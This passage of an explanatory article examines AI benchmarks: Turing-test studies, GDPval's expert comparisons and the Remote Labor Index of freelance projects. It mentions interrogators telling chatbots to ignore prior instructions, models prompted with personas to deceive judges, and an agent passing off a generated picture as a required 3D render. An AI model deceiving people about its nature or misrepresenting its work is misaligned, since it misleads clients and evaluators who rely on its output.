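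The most effective approaches, which few interrogators used, were typing something strange, such as nonsense words, and trying to break a chatbot out of its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had heard before. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because training text is full of descriptions of what it is like to be in love or to feel wind on one's face. In the 2024 study, by contrast, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. The two experiments differ in design, so the change may not come from better models alone.

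These results don't show that the questions caused the success, because more skilled interrogators may also have asked stranger questions. The students, for instance, asked more about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers did, but they also did better with nearly every other kind of question. They may have benefited from shared knowledge, such as campus slang and lunch spots.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). A witness's not knowing something was among the most reliable reasons.

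### Beating a real person

The machine's win rate of 73% means that interrogators picked the real person, who was also trying to seem human, only 27% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. A machine can match their idea of human writing better than an actual person does.

It is arguable whether GPT-4.5 passed, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict in its games would have been right 73% of the time, which means the machine and the people were distinguishable. The paper argues that the same could happen between two humans, since one might win most games by having a livelier manner. If the question is whether a machine can fool people, the higher score is a better result. For the stricter claim that nothing separates the two, LLaMA's 56% is the more relevant figure, though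 it rests on weaker evidence.

The people competing against the model were also not especially strong opponents. They had no assigned persona, and the paper raises the question of whether they would have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. It proposes higher stakes for participants in future experiments.

### Longer conversations and better-placed judges

Five minutes is the length Turing mentioned, but it is short. In the replication, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes each, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59.3% of its 150 games (95% interval 51–67%) and LLaMA won 55.6% of its 151 (48–63%). ELIZA won 16.8% of its 95 games.

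Neither language model fell below chance. But LLaMA had won 65% of the five-minute games against Prolific workers, and ELIZA 27%, so both did worse with more time. Either drop could be luck, but together they suggest that more time helps interrogators somewhat. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is harder to interpret, because both the model and the time limit changed.

The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but they were a much easier test than that suggests, because each participant acted as judge and witness at once and the median judge asked only five questions. Nobody in these studies held an hour of continuous conversation, which Jones and Bergen think might be more exacting. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also argues for longer tests, and for adding voice and video. Voice does seem to help judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026),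 judges listened to spoken dialogues and correctly identified 84% of those between a person and a machine.

The three San Diego experiments do not show whether expert judges would do better. Neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use reliably predicted which judges guessed right, but the judges were ordinary users, and none of the experiments tested specialists or people who had practised with feedback. Insiders may have an advantage on their own subject. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

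*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used judges who knew the person being imitated. The team built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages, and had 20 friends and colleagues chat with the author and the system together. The judges picked the real author 13 times out of 20. When the system competed against a human friend who was also impersonating the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Both results could be due to chance. The rules also barred personal questions unrelated to the set topic, such as what someone gave the author for a birthday, which a suspicious friend would ask.

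### Clues that people miss

Interrogators may fail to tell two witnesses apart because the conversations contain no usable clue or because they overlook it. For *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right on 54.6% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right on 89.4%.

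The persona prompt made both human and language-model judges less accurate. Human accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9% and Opus's from 95.8% to 59.0%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. But GPTZero was only 59% accurate on ELIZA, which Opus identified every time, so GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. The strong judges were also released after the models they judged, and may have been trained on text from those models.

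The conversations did contain clues, and a larger experiment tested why people miss them. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), 3,824 people each saw two written answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. People were much worse at picking out GPT-5's answers than GPT-4's. Their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 is guessing, was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.09 at the same task.

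People had learned to expect long answers from machines, which helped them identify GPT-4 but not GPT-5, whose answers were about as long as human ones. Participants who often used chatbots relied on better clues, contrary to what Jones and Bergen found in live chat. Participants judged single answers from a model that had not been told to sound human, so these clues may not work when a prompt gives the model a persona.

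The Finnish judges made a similar mistake. In 23 assessments they treated colloquial language as a sign of a human writer. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In 1950, arithmetic and chess seemed to be the hard part of imitating a person. Machines have since surpassed people at both, so being good at them no longer makes a witness seem human.

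A sceptic could dismiss slang and deliberate vagueness as simple tricks. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* argues that tricks alone would not be enough, because a machine in a three-party game has to seem more human than a real person. I think this is only half convincing as evidence about the mind behind the messages. If judges rely on outdated ideas of how machines write, as many of the Finnish ones did, well-chosen slang may be most of what a machine needs to pass. But ELIZA also used tricks and won 23% of its games, so what GPT-4.5 did over several minutes of unscripted conversation was considerably harder.

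The evidence about deception is more direct. In UC San Diego's account, Jones described the test as "a game about lying" for the models. Every interrogator in the three-party games knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. Someone who gets a message from a stranger online usually has no such warning and no real person to compare the stranger with, and Jones and Bergen expected people to be easier to fool in that situation than in the experiment.

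## GDPval: blind comparison of professional deliverables

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of professional work named after gross domestic product. A judge who does the relevant kind of work for a living compares two *deliverables* (finished pieces of work such as reports, spreadsheets or slides) produced from the same brief, one by a person and one by a machine. As in Turing's game, the judge does not know which is which, but here the task is to decide which is better.

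### Building the test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, health care, finance and government. For each sector, it includes the five occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly at a computer (four in retail). Together, people in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

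To find out which occupations are mostly digital, the team had GPT-4o label every task on the US Department of Labor's list for each occupation as digital or manual. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighted by how frequent and important they are. Even registered nurses qualified, at 81%, as did counter and rental clerks, at 64%, partly because GPT-4o counted answering the telephone as digital. For a job like nursing, GDPval therefore tests paperwork, such as a care plan, but not bedside care.

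The task writers had 14 years of experience on average, and fewer than one applicant in ten passed the screening. Each writer based the tasks on work from their own career, wrote the briefs, gathered any reference files, and produced the deliverables for the models to match. Reviewers checked every task at least three times, and five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and its launch scores come from those 220.

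OpenAI estimates that the average task takes an expert seven hours. That figure is rough, since the paper's cost analysis uses 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) for the public tasks, while its summary table gives a mean of 9.5 hours. A few very long tasks pull the average up. Half of the public tasks take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

### From brief to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, published by a firm that tests models independently, reprints the brief of one public task for audio and video technicians. The technician tours with a five-person band and has to draw a one-page stage plot for the band's management to send to each venue before the crew sets up. The two singers wear in-ear monitors but also want their voices in the wedges, the floor loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer also sings, has no in-ear monitor, and needs a wedge at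 about ten o'clock. The bass player wants a microphone for banter and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box.

The deliverable is a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for all the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Much of it is either right or wrong. It should show six inputs, four microphones and two connection boxes. "Stage right" means the performers' right, so the bass player belongs on the left of the page, and anyone who misses this reverses the whole band from left to right. But a plot can get all of that right and still be too cluttered for a stage crew to read in a hurry.

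For each task, OpenAI collected three attempts from every model and had three experts from the relevant occupation grade each attempt. The experts read the brief and reference files, ranked the unlabelled deliverables and explained their choice. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time expert work.

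The graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the deliverables' style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### Scores from human graders

The main result is the *win-or-tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's deliverable as good as or better than the professional's. At launch Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 47.6%. It counts in favour of the test that OpenAI, which created it, ranked a rival's model first. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives GPT-5's rate as 38.8%, but wrongly describes these figures as the share of cases in which the AI beat the expert, leaving out ties. GPT-4o, from spring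 2024, had a rate of about 12.5%.

In December 2025 OpenAI reported a GDPval score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2025), far above the score of GPT-5, released the same year. Some of the rise could come from training aimed at this kind of task. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could raise the GDPval score, and that the score rose. The score alone can't show whether such training teaches a model to write better reports in general or mainly teaches it what GDPval's graders like, which would benefit clients less.

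OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which uses longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this benchmark than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% fewer output tokens (the units of text that a model writes). Outsiders cannot rerun GDPval v2 because it is internal, and the reported gain is over another model, not over a professional.

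### Scores from AI graders

Outsiders can test models on the 220 public tasks, but few can pay for thousands of hours of expert grading. In GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, AI judges replace the experts. The models work as agents with a command line and a web browser, and the judges compare their deliverables in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a competitor rated D points above another is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their meetings.

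The ratings have changed meaning twice in 2026. In early June Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version with 1890, according to Artificial Analysis. On June 16 the firm announced a second version, which set human performance at 1000, introduced a rotating panel of frontier models as judges, and let agents take 250 steps instead of 100. On this version Opus 4.8 scored 1638, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1818. Version 2.1 instead sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In late November Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so these three are effectively tied.

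Taken literally, Fable 5's 818-point lead over human performance means that it would win about 99% of comparisons with a professional. That is hard to reconcile with the 70.9% of wins and ties that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.2 half a year earlier. Models improved in those months, but the AI judges may also prefer AI work more than experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5 and found that it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. Rotating the judges helps with a judge's bias towards its own model family, but not with preferences that all the judges share.

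Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, objected to the AI judges and the unclear basis of the human rating. His objection seems right for comparing models with people. It matters less for ranking models, especially when the gaps are large, but some models may be better than others at pleasing AI judges.

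In June GDPval-AA had the largest weight, 20%, in Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists it outside the index. The index's main test of office work is now AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through simulated projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of source files.

### Occupations, file types and length

At launch, the strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model had a low rate in some other sectors. Results also varied by occupation, with several models near parity in some and all models low in others. The occupation figures are weak evidence because each rests on five public tasks. If a model's true rate in an occupation were 50%, the measured rate could easily be 10 or 20 points off.

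Models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Results vary widely by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 reached 45% on spreadsheets, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 reached 36% on spreadsheets and 22% on plain text. The Decoder suspects that graders are swayed by neat layout, which plain text lacks. Claude was the best model on appearance, so this may well explain part of its lead.

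Layout probably doesn't explain all of the difference between file types. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. GPT-5 also did better on spreadsheets than on plain text, even though its files often had obvious formatting faults. If layout alone explained the difference, those faults would probably have hurt its results more.

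### Why experts rejected the models' work

Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into categories. The table sums their detailed figures to show each kind of fault as a share of all deliverables from the model being graded.

| Reason for preferring the human's work | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
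| Instructions not followed (missing files or content, wrong format) | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Unusable files or broken formatting | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Total | 14.8% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 34.8% |

Most of the listed faults are ones a client would notice as soon as they opened the files. Gemini and Grok, for example, often promised a file and didn't deliver it. But Claude lost 52% of its comparisons and GPT-5 lost 61%, so the listed faults account for less than a third of their losses. In most of their other losses, the professional's work was presumably better, perhaps because it was more detailed or showed better judgement.

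The categories are also somewhat unstable. In their 2025 preprint, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. In the figures of the later version, it failed to follow instructions nearly twice as often as it made formatting errors. The low rate of factual errors includes only errors that graders noticed and gave as their reason. A grader who spends an hour or two on a task that took the writer a day could miss a plausible but wrong number.

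Some formatting faults were easy to fix. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. They also had the model make four attempts and used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The prompting raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points, but 64% of its slide decks still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%.

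GPT-5 did worse when the team shortened the briefs to 42% of their original length, leaving out context such as where in the files to find the data. It struggled to work out what it needed. Critics similarly argue that the tasks are too self-contained.

### A hundred times faster

At launch OpenAI wrote that frontier models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that this counts only the time the model runs and the price of running it. In practice someone has to check the draft and redo it if it is no good. Suppose a person needs H hours to do the task alone, checking a draft takes R hours, and the draft is usable with probability w. The person always spends R hours checking, and with probability 1 − w also spends H hours doing the task, so the expected time is

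R + (1 − w)H.

With H = 7, R = 1.5 and w = 0.476 (Claude's rate at launch), this comes to 1.5 + 0.524 × 7, or about 5.2 hours. The person saves about a quarter of the 7 hours, and the model's speed hardly affects the total.

Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation with measured values of 404 minutes for the task and 109 for checking, plus the few minutes the model runs. They also calculated the result if the person keeps asking for new drafts until one is usable.

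| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without checking | One draft, then redo it if necessary | New drafts until one is usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of these models and the only one that made people slower. Using a model's drafts saves time only if the share that are usable, w, is greater than R/H, the time it takes to check a draft divided by the time it takes a person to do the task. Here R/H is 109/404, or 27%. Even if every draft were usable, a person who spent 109 minutes checking each one would be at most 404/109, or 3.7, times faster. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a person if the cost of checking is excluded and 1.18 times cheaper if it is included.

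The reported speed advantage over professionals has kept falling as models have improved. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* reports OpenAI's later figure, just over eleven times faster. If that applies to the same tasks, GPT-5.2 ran for more than half an hour on a typical one. But with its win-or-tie rate of 70.9%, the formula gives a 44% saving in human work, from 6.7 hours to about 3.8, and the person can do something else while the model runs.

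Several assumptions in the calculation understate the savings from using the models. It treats every draft that lost to the professional's work as useless and assumes the person starts over instead of repairing it. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about half of them acceptable but weaker than the human's, and preferred the model's work in another 23%. If all of these count as usable, w for GPT-5 rises from 39% to about 82%, and the saving from about a tenth to just over half. The calculation also leaves out the time many firms already spend checking their employees' work.

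Other assumptions favour the models. The formula assumes that the person recognises every bad draft, and it leaves out the time needed to write a brief as complete as GDPval's. The last column of the table also assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success as the one before, but METR found that GPT-5 failed on some tasks every time. On those tasks, the person would spend 109 minutes on each new draft without getting a usable one. The formula's estimate of a quarter for Claude Opus 4.1 could therefore be too high or too low, but a hundredfold speed-up is impossible while a person checks the work.

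### What a rate of 50% means

A model that matches the professionals will win or tie more than 50% of comparisons if there are any ties. Suppose two equally good accountants did every task and judges called a share t of the comparisons ties. Each accountant would win or tie in (1 + t)/2 of them, which is 55% if a tenth are ties. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6%, so it was a little more than 2.4 percentage points short of parity. GPT-5.2, at 70.9%, was above parity unless more than 42% of its comparisons were ties.

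Disagreement among graders also pulls scores towards 50%, which is what every model would get from a judge who tossed a coin. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random verdicts, so each verdict involves quite a lot of chance. Models scoring below 50% are therefore probably weaker than their scores indicate, and those scoring above 50% are probably stronger.

The rate also leaves out how much better or worse each deliverable was. A model that is slightly better than the professional on 60 tasks and dangerously wrong on the other 40 gets the same 60% as one that is slightly worse on those 40. Experts rated roughly 29% of GPT-5's losses as bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the losses were rated catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

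GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, which is about 1.8% of all its deliverables, or one in 55. Someone who used it for 50 such tasks without checking would have about a 60% chance of at least one catastrophic result. The average public task costs $361 in an expert's time, so uncaught catastrophic errors would cancel the whole saving if they cost about $20,000 each on average. A misdiagnosis or a lawsuit could easily cost more than that, but a bad stage plot probably wouldn't.

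These figures could be too low or too high. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the severity only of deliverables that lost, so the figures would miss a dangerous mistake in a report that won because it looked good. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may make such mistakes less often. Professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, and the study did not measure how often.

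## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of complete jobs that freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients, whereas GDPval's tasks are pieces of professional work that mostly take a few hours. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI released the RLI in October 2025. At the time, the best AI agent could finish 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, the best agent could finish 41.3%.

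### Collecting the projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) advertised on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited had completed an average of 89 jobs on the site. A few dozen more projects came from elsewhere, mostly from people who had published their work online. The team started with 550 projects and kept 240, in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, architecture, product design and data analysis.

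Each project has a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished deliverable. One project is a browser game in which falling objects merge when they touch, with files totaling under 5 MB. Another is a set of five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds whose stem swaps out for a fresh battery. The freelancers reported how long they worked and what they earned. The projects took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours and a maximum of 450. Half of them cost $200 or less, the average is $633, and the total is $143,991.

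The index covers only work that a person can do alone at a computer and that a grader can assess immediately. This excludes tutoring, customer service and project management, which involve dealing with clients or colleagues, and search-engine optimisation, which takes time to show results. Most legal work is missing because it contains personal information. The team also left out content writing and related categories because models could already do many of those projects. Leaving out those categories makes the scores lower than they would be on a random sample of Upwork jobs, while the lack of client work probably makes them higher.

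### Three graders and a reasonable client

A grader reads the brief, opens the freelancer's files and the agent's files in a web viewer, and marks the agent's work 1, 2 or 3. A 1 means a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work. A 2 means it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's version, and a 3 means it is better than the freelancer's version. Three people grade each deliverable and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues found detailed checklists inadequate, because a design can satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

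Unlike GDPval's graders, the Remote Labor Index's graders know which version the AI agent made, and their training covers typical AI faults such as garbled text in images. That could make them harsher, but they are also instructed to forgive any minor flaw in the agent's version that the freelancer's version shares.

The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement that high is expected by chance when nearly every deliverable fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of deliverables without opening them would also agree about 94% of the time. The team's audits are better evidence that the grading was accurate. The team rechecked every deliverable that had passed, and two members regraded 50 random projects and found none that the graders had wrongly failed. However, a sample of 50 can only rule out a wrongful failure rate above 5.8%. If the rate were 5%, the best score should have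 been about 7% instead of 2.5%.

The automation rate does not measure progress that falls short of an acceptable result. The team therefore also has graders compare two agents' deliverables and decide which is nearer to completing the project or, if both have completed it, which is better. They convert the results into Elo scores, with the freelancers fixed at 1,000. In 2025 Manus, an agent from Butterfly Effect, led the agents with 509. ChatGPT agent came third by Elo score but fifth by automation rate, where a single project could change its rank.

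Manus completed six projects, for which freelancers had earned $1,720 in total, or about $287 each. These made up 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper ones.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

The first big jump came in mid-2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives its success rate as 16.1%, which is 35 of the 218 projects tested. The other 22 went untested because the US government restricted access to the model before the team had finished. Fable 5's rate on all 240 projects would have been 14.6% if it had failed those 22 and 23.8% if it had passed them, well ahead of Opus 4.8 in either case.

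The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports that Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects, which matches 38 out of 240. If the earlier verdicts did not change, Fable 5 passed three of the 22 projects missing from the earlier result, a similar rate to the rest.

The leaderboard of 10 November 2026 appears in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The last column of the table is calculated from the rates.

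| Model | Scores published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
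| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, chance could move a score near 20% by about five points either way, so the four models just below Fable 5.2 are roughly tied. Fable 5.2's lead over them is much too large to be due to chance.

Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025, because the setup also changed. In the first tests, the average run cost $2.34, and the team's own computer-use scaffold stopped an agent after an hour by default. By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor if the task needed one, and a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.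 Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran in the same scaffold, so comparing them better reflects the models themselves.

At those budgets, an agent is not always cheaper than a freelancer. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $633. Most runs probably cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to check which deliverables were acceptable.

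The Center for AI Safety says that the best score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. This fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, which is about four doublings. That pace can't continue for long, because two more doublings would exceed 100%, and the remaining projects may be harder. Scale AI reports that agents do best on audio, images, reports and finding data, and worst on projects with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side.

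### A ring, an advertisement and a bathroom

Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. Mazeika and colleagues sorted graders' comments on about 400 evaluations and found that 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Another drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. The commonest fault, in 46% of deliverables, was poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes. (A deliverable could have several faults.)

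By mid-2026 the faults were often harder to see. The Center for AI Safety shows the work that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 delivered on three projects. None of Fable 5's three submissions would have passed as finished work.

In the first project, a client wanted her engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of a rectangular emerald cut. The freelancer had to deliver a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than any earlier agent's, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were simple rounded shapes that a jeweller would have found unprofessional on closer inspection.

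The second project was a one-minute animated advertisement for Skyline Tree Services. The only input file was a recorded voiceover, so the agent had to invent every image and time it to the words. The newer models produced smoother movement and matched the sound better, but their work still fell short of the freelancer's.

The third was the redesign of an apartment, starting from a scanned land-registry plan, photos of the bathroom and some measurements. The original brief, which Mazeika and colleagues reprint, required three bathroom designs with at least three pictures of each, six furniture layouts, plans for lighting, floors and electrical outlets, and a clean tracing of the old plan. The old plan was metric, but the furniture layouts had to give key dimensions in feet and inches. All the documents had to describe the same rooms, so an error in the tracing could make the later ones wrong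 too.

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from a 3D model, as the brief required. The 3D model it also delivered was a misshapen block without surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid, then discovered the problem when a contractor opened the 3D model or when the client asked to see the same bathroom from another angle.

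### Why AI judges were too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, an agent that opens the human and AI deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team calibrated the judge on four earlier models, adjusting a single threshold until it passed about as many of their deliverables as human graders had, around 3%. They then tested it on two newer models.

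| Model | Human graders | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

If the judge graded all 240 projects, it passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, at least 28 of which the human graders had rejected. At the other reasonable thresholds the team tried, the judge still passed about two and a half to three times as many deliverables as the human graders did. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help show which of two models is better, but not how much of the work either can do.

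According to the Center, judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To expose the faked bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program, turn the model around and look at its shape. Agents are especially bad at operating such programs, so the judge fails for the same reason the worker did.

Calibration probably made this worse, because the early models' failures were often obvious, such as an empty file or a truncated video, and a threshold that catches those may miss a hidden fault in a polished deliverable. The same worry applies, less strongly, to the human graders. In 2025 they took about 11 minutes per deliverable on average and stopped as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to agree less and take longer as agents improved. The graders' accuracy matters much more now that 99 deliverables pass instead of six.

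### Why scores are so far below GDPval's

GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval in December 2025, but it automated only 2.5% of the projects on the RLI. Even allowing for different settings, the model looks far more capable of professional work on GDPval than on the RLI.

Project length does not seem to explain the difference in results between the RLI and GDPval, although the average RLI project takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the RLI did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. For this reason the Center does not calculate time horizons from the RLI.

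The kind of work explains more of the gap between GDPval and RLI results. GDPval consists largely of documents, which language models are good at producing. Most RLI projects need drawings, sound, video or 3D models, and the agent has to look at or listen to its own work to notice mistakes. The RLI also excludes most writing work, on which models would have scored well.

The standards differ too. On GDPval, a flawed report can win if the professional's report is worse, and a model as good as the professional gets about 50%. On the RLI, the freelancer's version has already satisfied a client or passed the team's review, and one fatal flaw makes the agent fail. A second freelancer doing the same jobs would presumably fail some too, so a score of 100% may be more than a typical professional could achieve.

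Both tests are limited because they give the agent a complete brief and all the files it needs. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such tests would therefore not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

### What has happened to freelance work

Demand for freelancers began to fall long before agents could finish projects like these. The Decoder describes a study of 1.4 million listings on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, postings for easily automated jobs fell by 21% compared with manual-intensive jobs. Postings for writing fell by 30%, and those for software and web development by about 21%. Two years later, the best agent still completed only 2.5% of RLI projects.

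One reason is that the RLI's automation rate counts an agent's work only if it is as good as a professional's, and clients may accept less. A café owner who needs a poster may prefer a slightly worse one for almost nothing to a good one for $200. The index would record the agent's poster as a failure, but the freelancer would still lose the job. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that Upwork told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less in the first quarter of 2026, which fits this explanation. More than half of the RLI's projects are in that price range. Huxiu also reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell by 19.1%.

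Demand can also shrink when AI does only part of a project. Suppose an explainer video takes a freelancer 30 hours. If the client writes the script with a model and the freelancer uses one to draw the backgrounds, the job may take 18 hours. That is 12 fewer hours of paid work, even though no agent could have made the whole video.

Freelancers may make up some of the loss by taking on larger jobs. On the Polish platform Useme, copywriting contracts fell by 12% in a year and translation contracts by 14%, while the median value of a copywriting job rose by more than 22%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*. The head of Useme attributes this to a shift from small tasks to larger projects. But the median would also rise if the cheapest jobs disappeared, without anyone earning more. Video production contracts grew by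 more than two thirds over the same year.

*Work at the Frontier*, a study that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, likewise found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for other postings of the same kind in the same month, and hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, so clients were ordering more work but paying little more per hour. These are correlations, and clients with big projects may be more likely to mention AI. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI makes freelance projects bigger, because OpenAI sells AI and Upwork takes a share of freelancers' fees.

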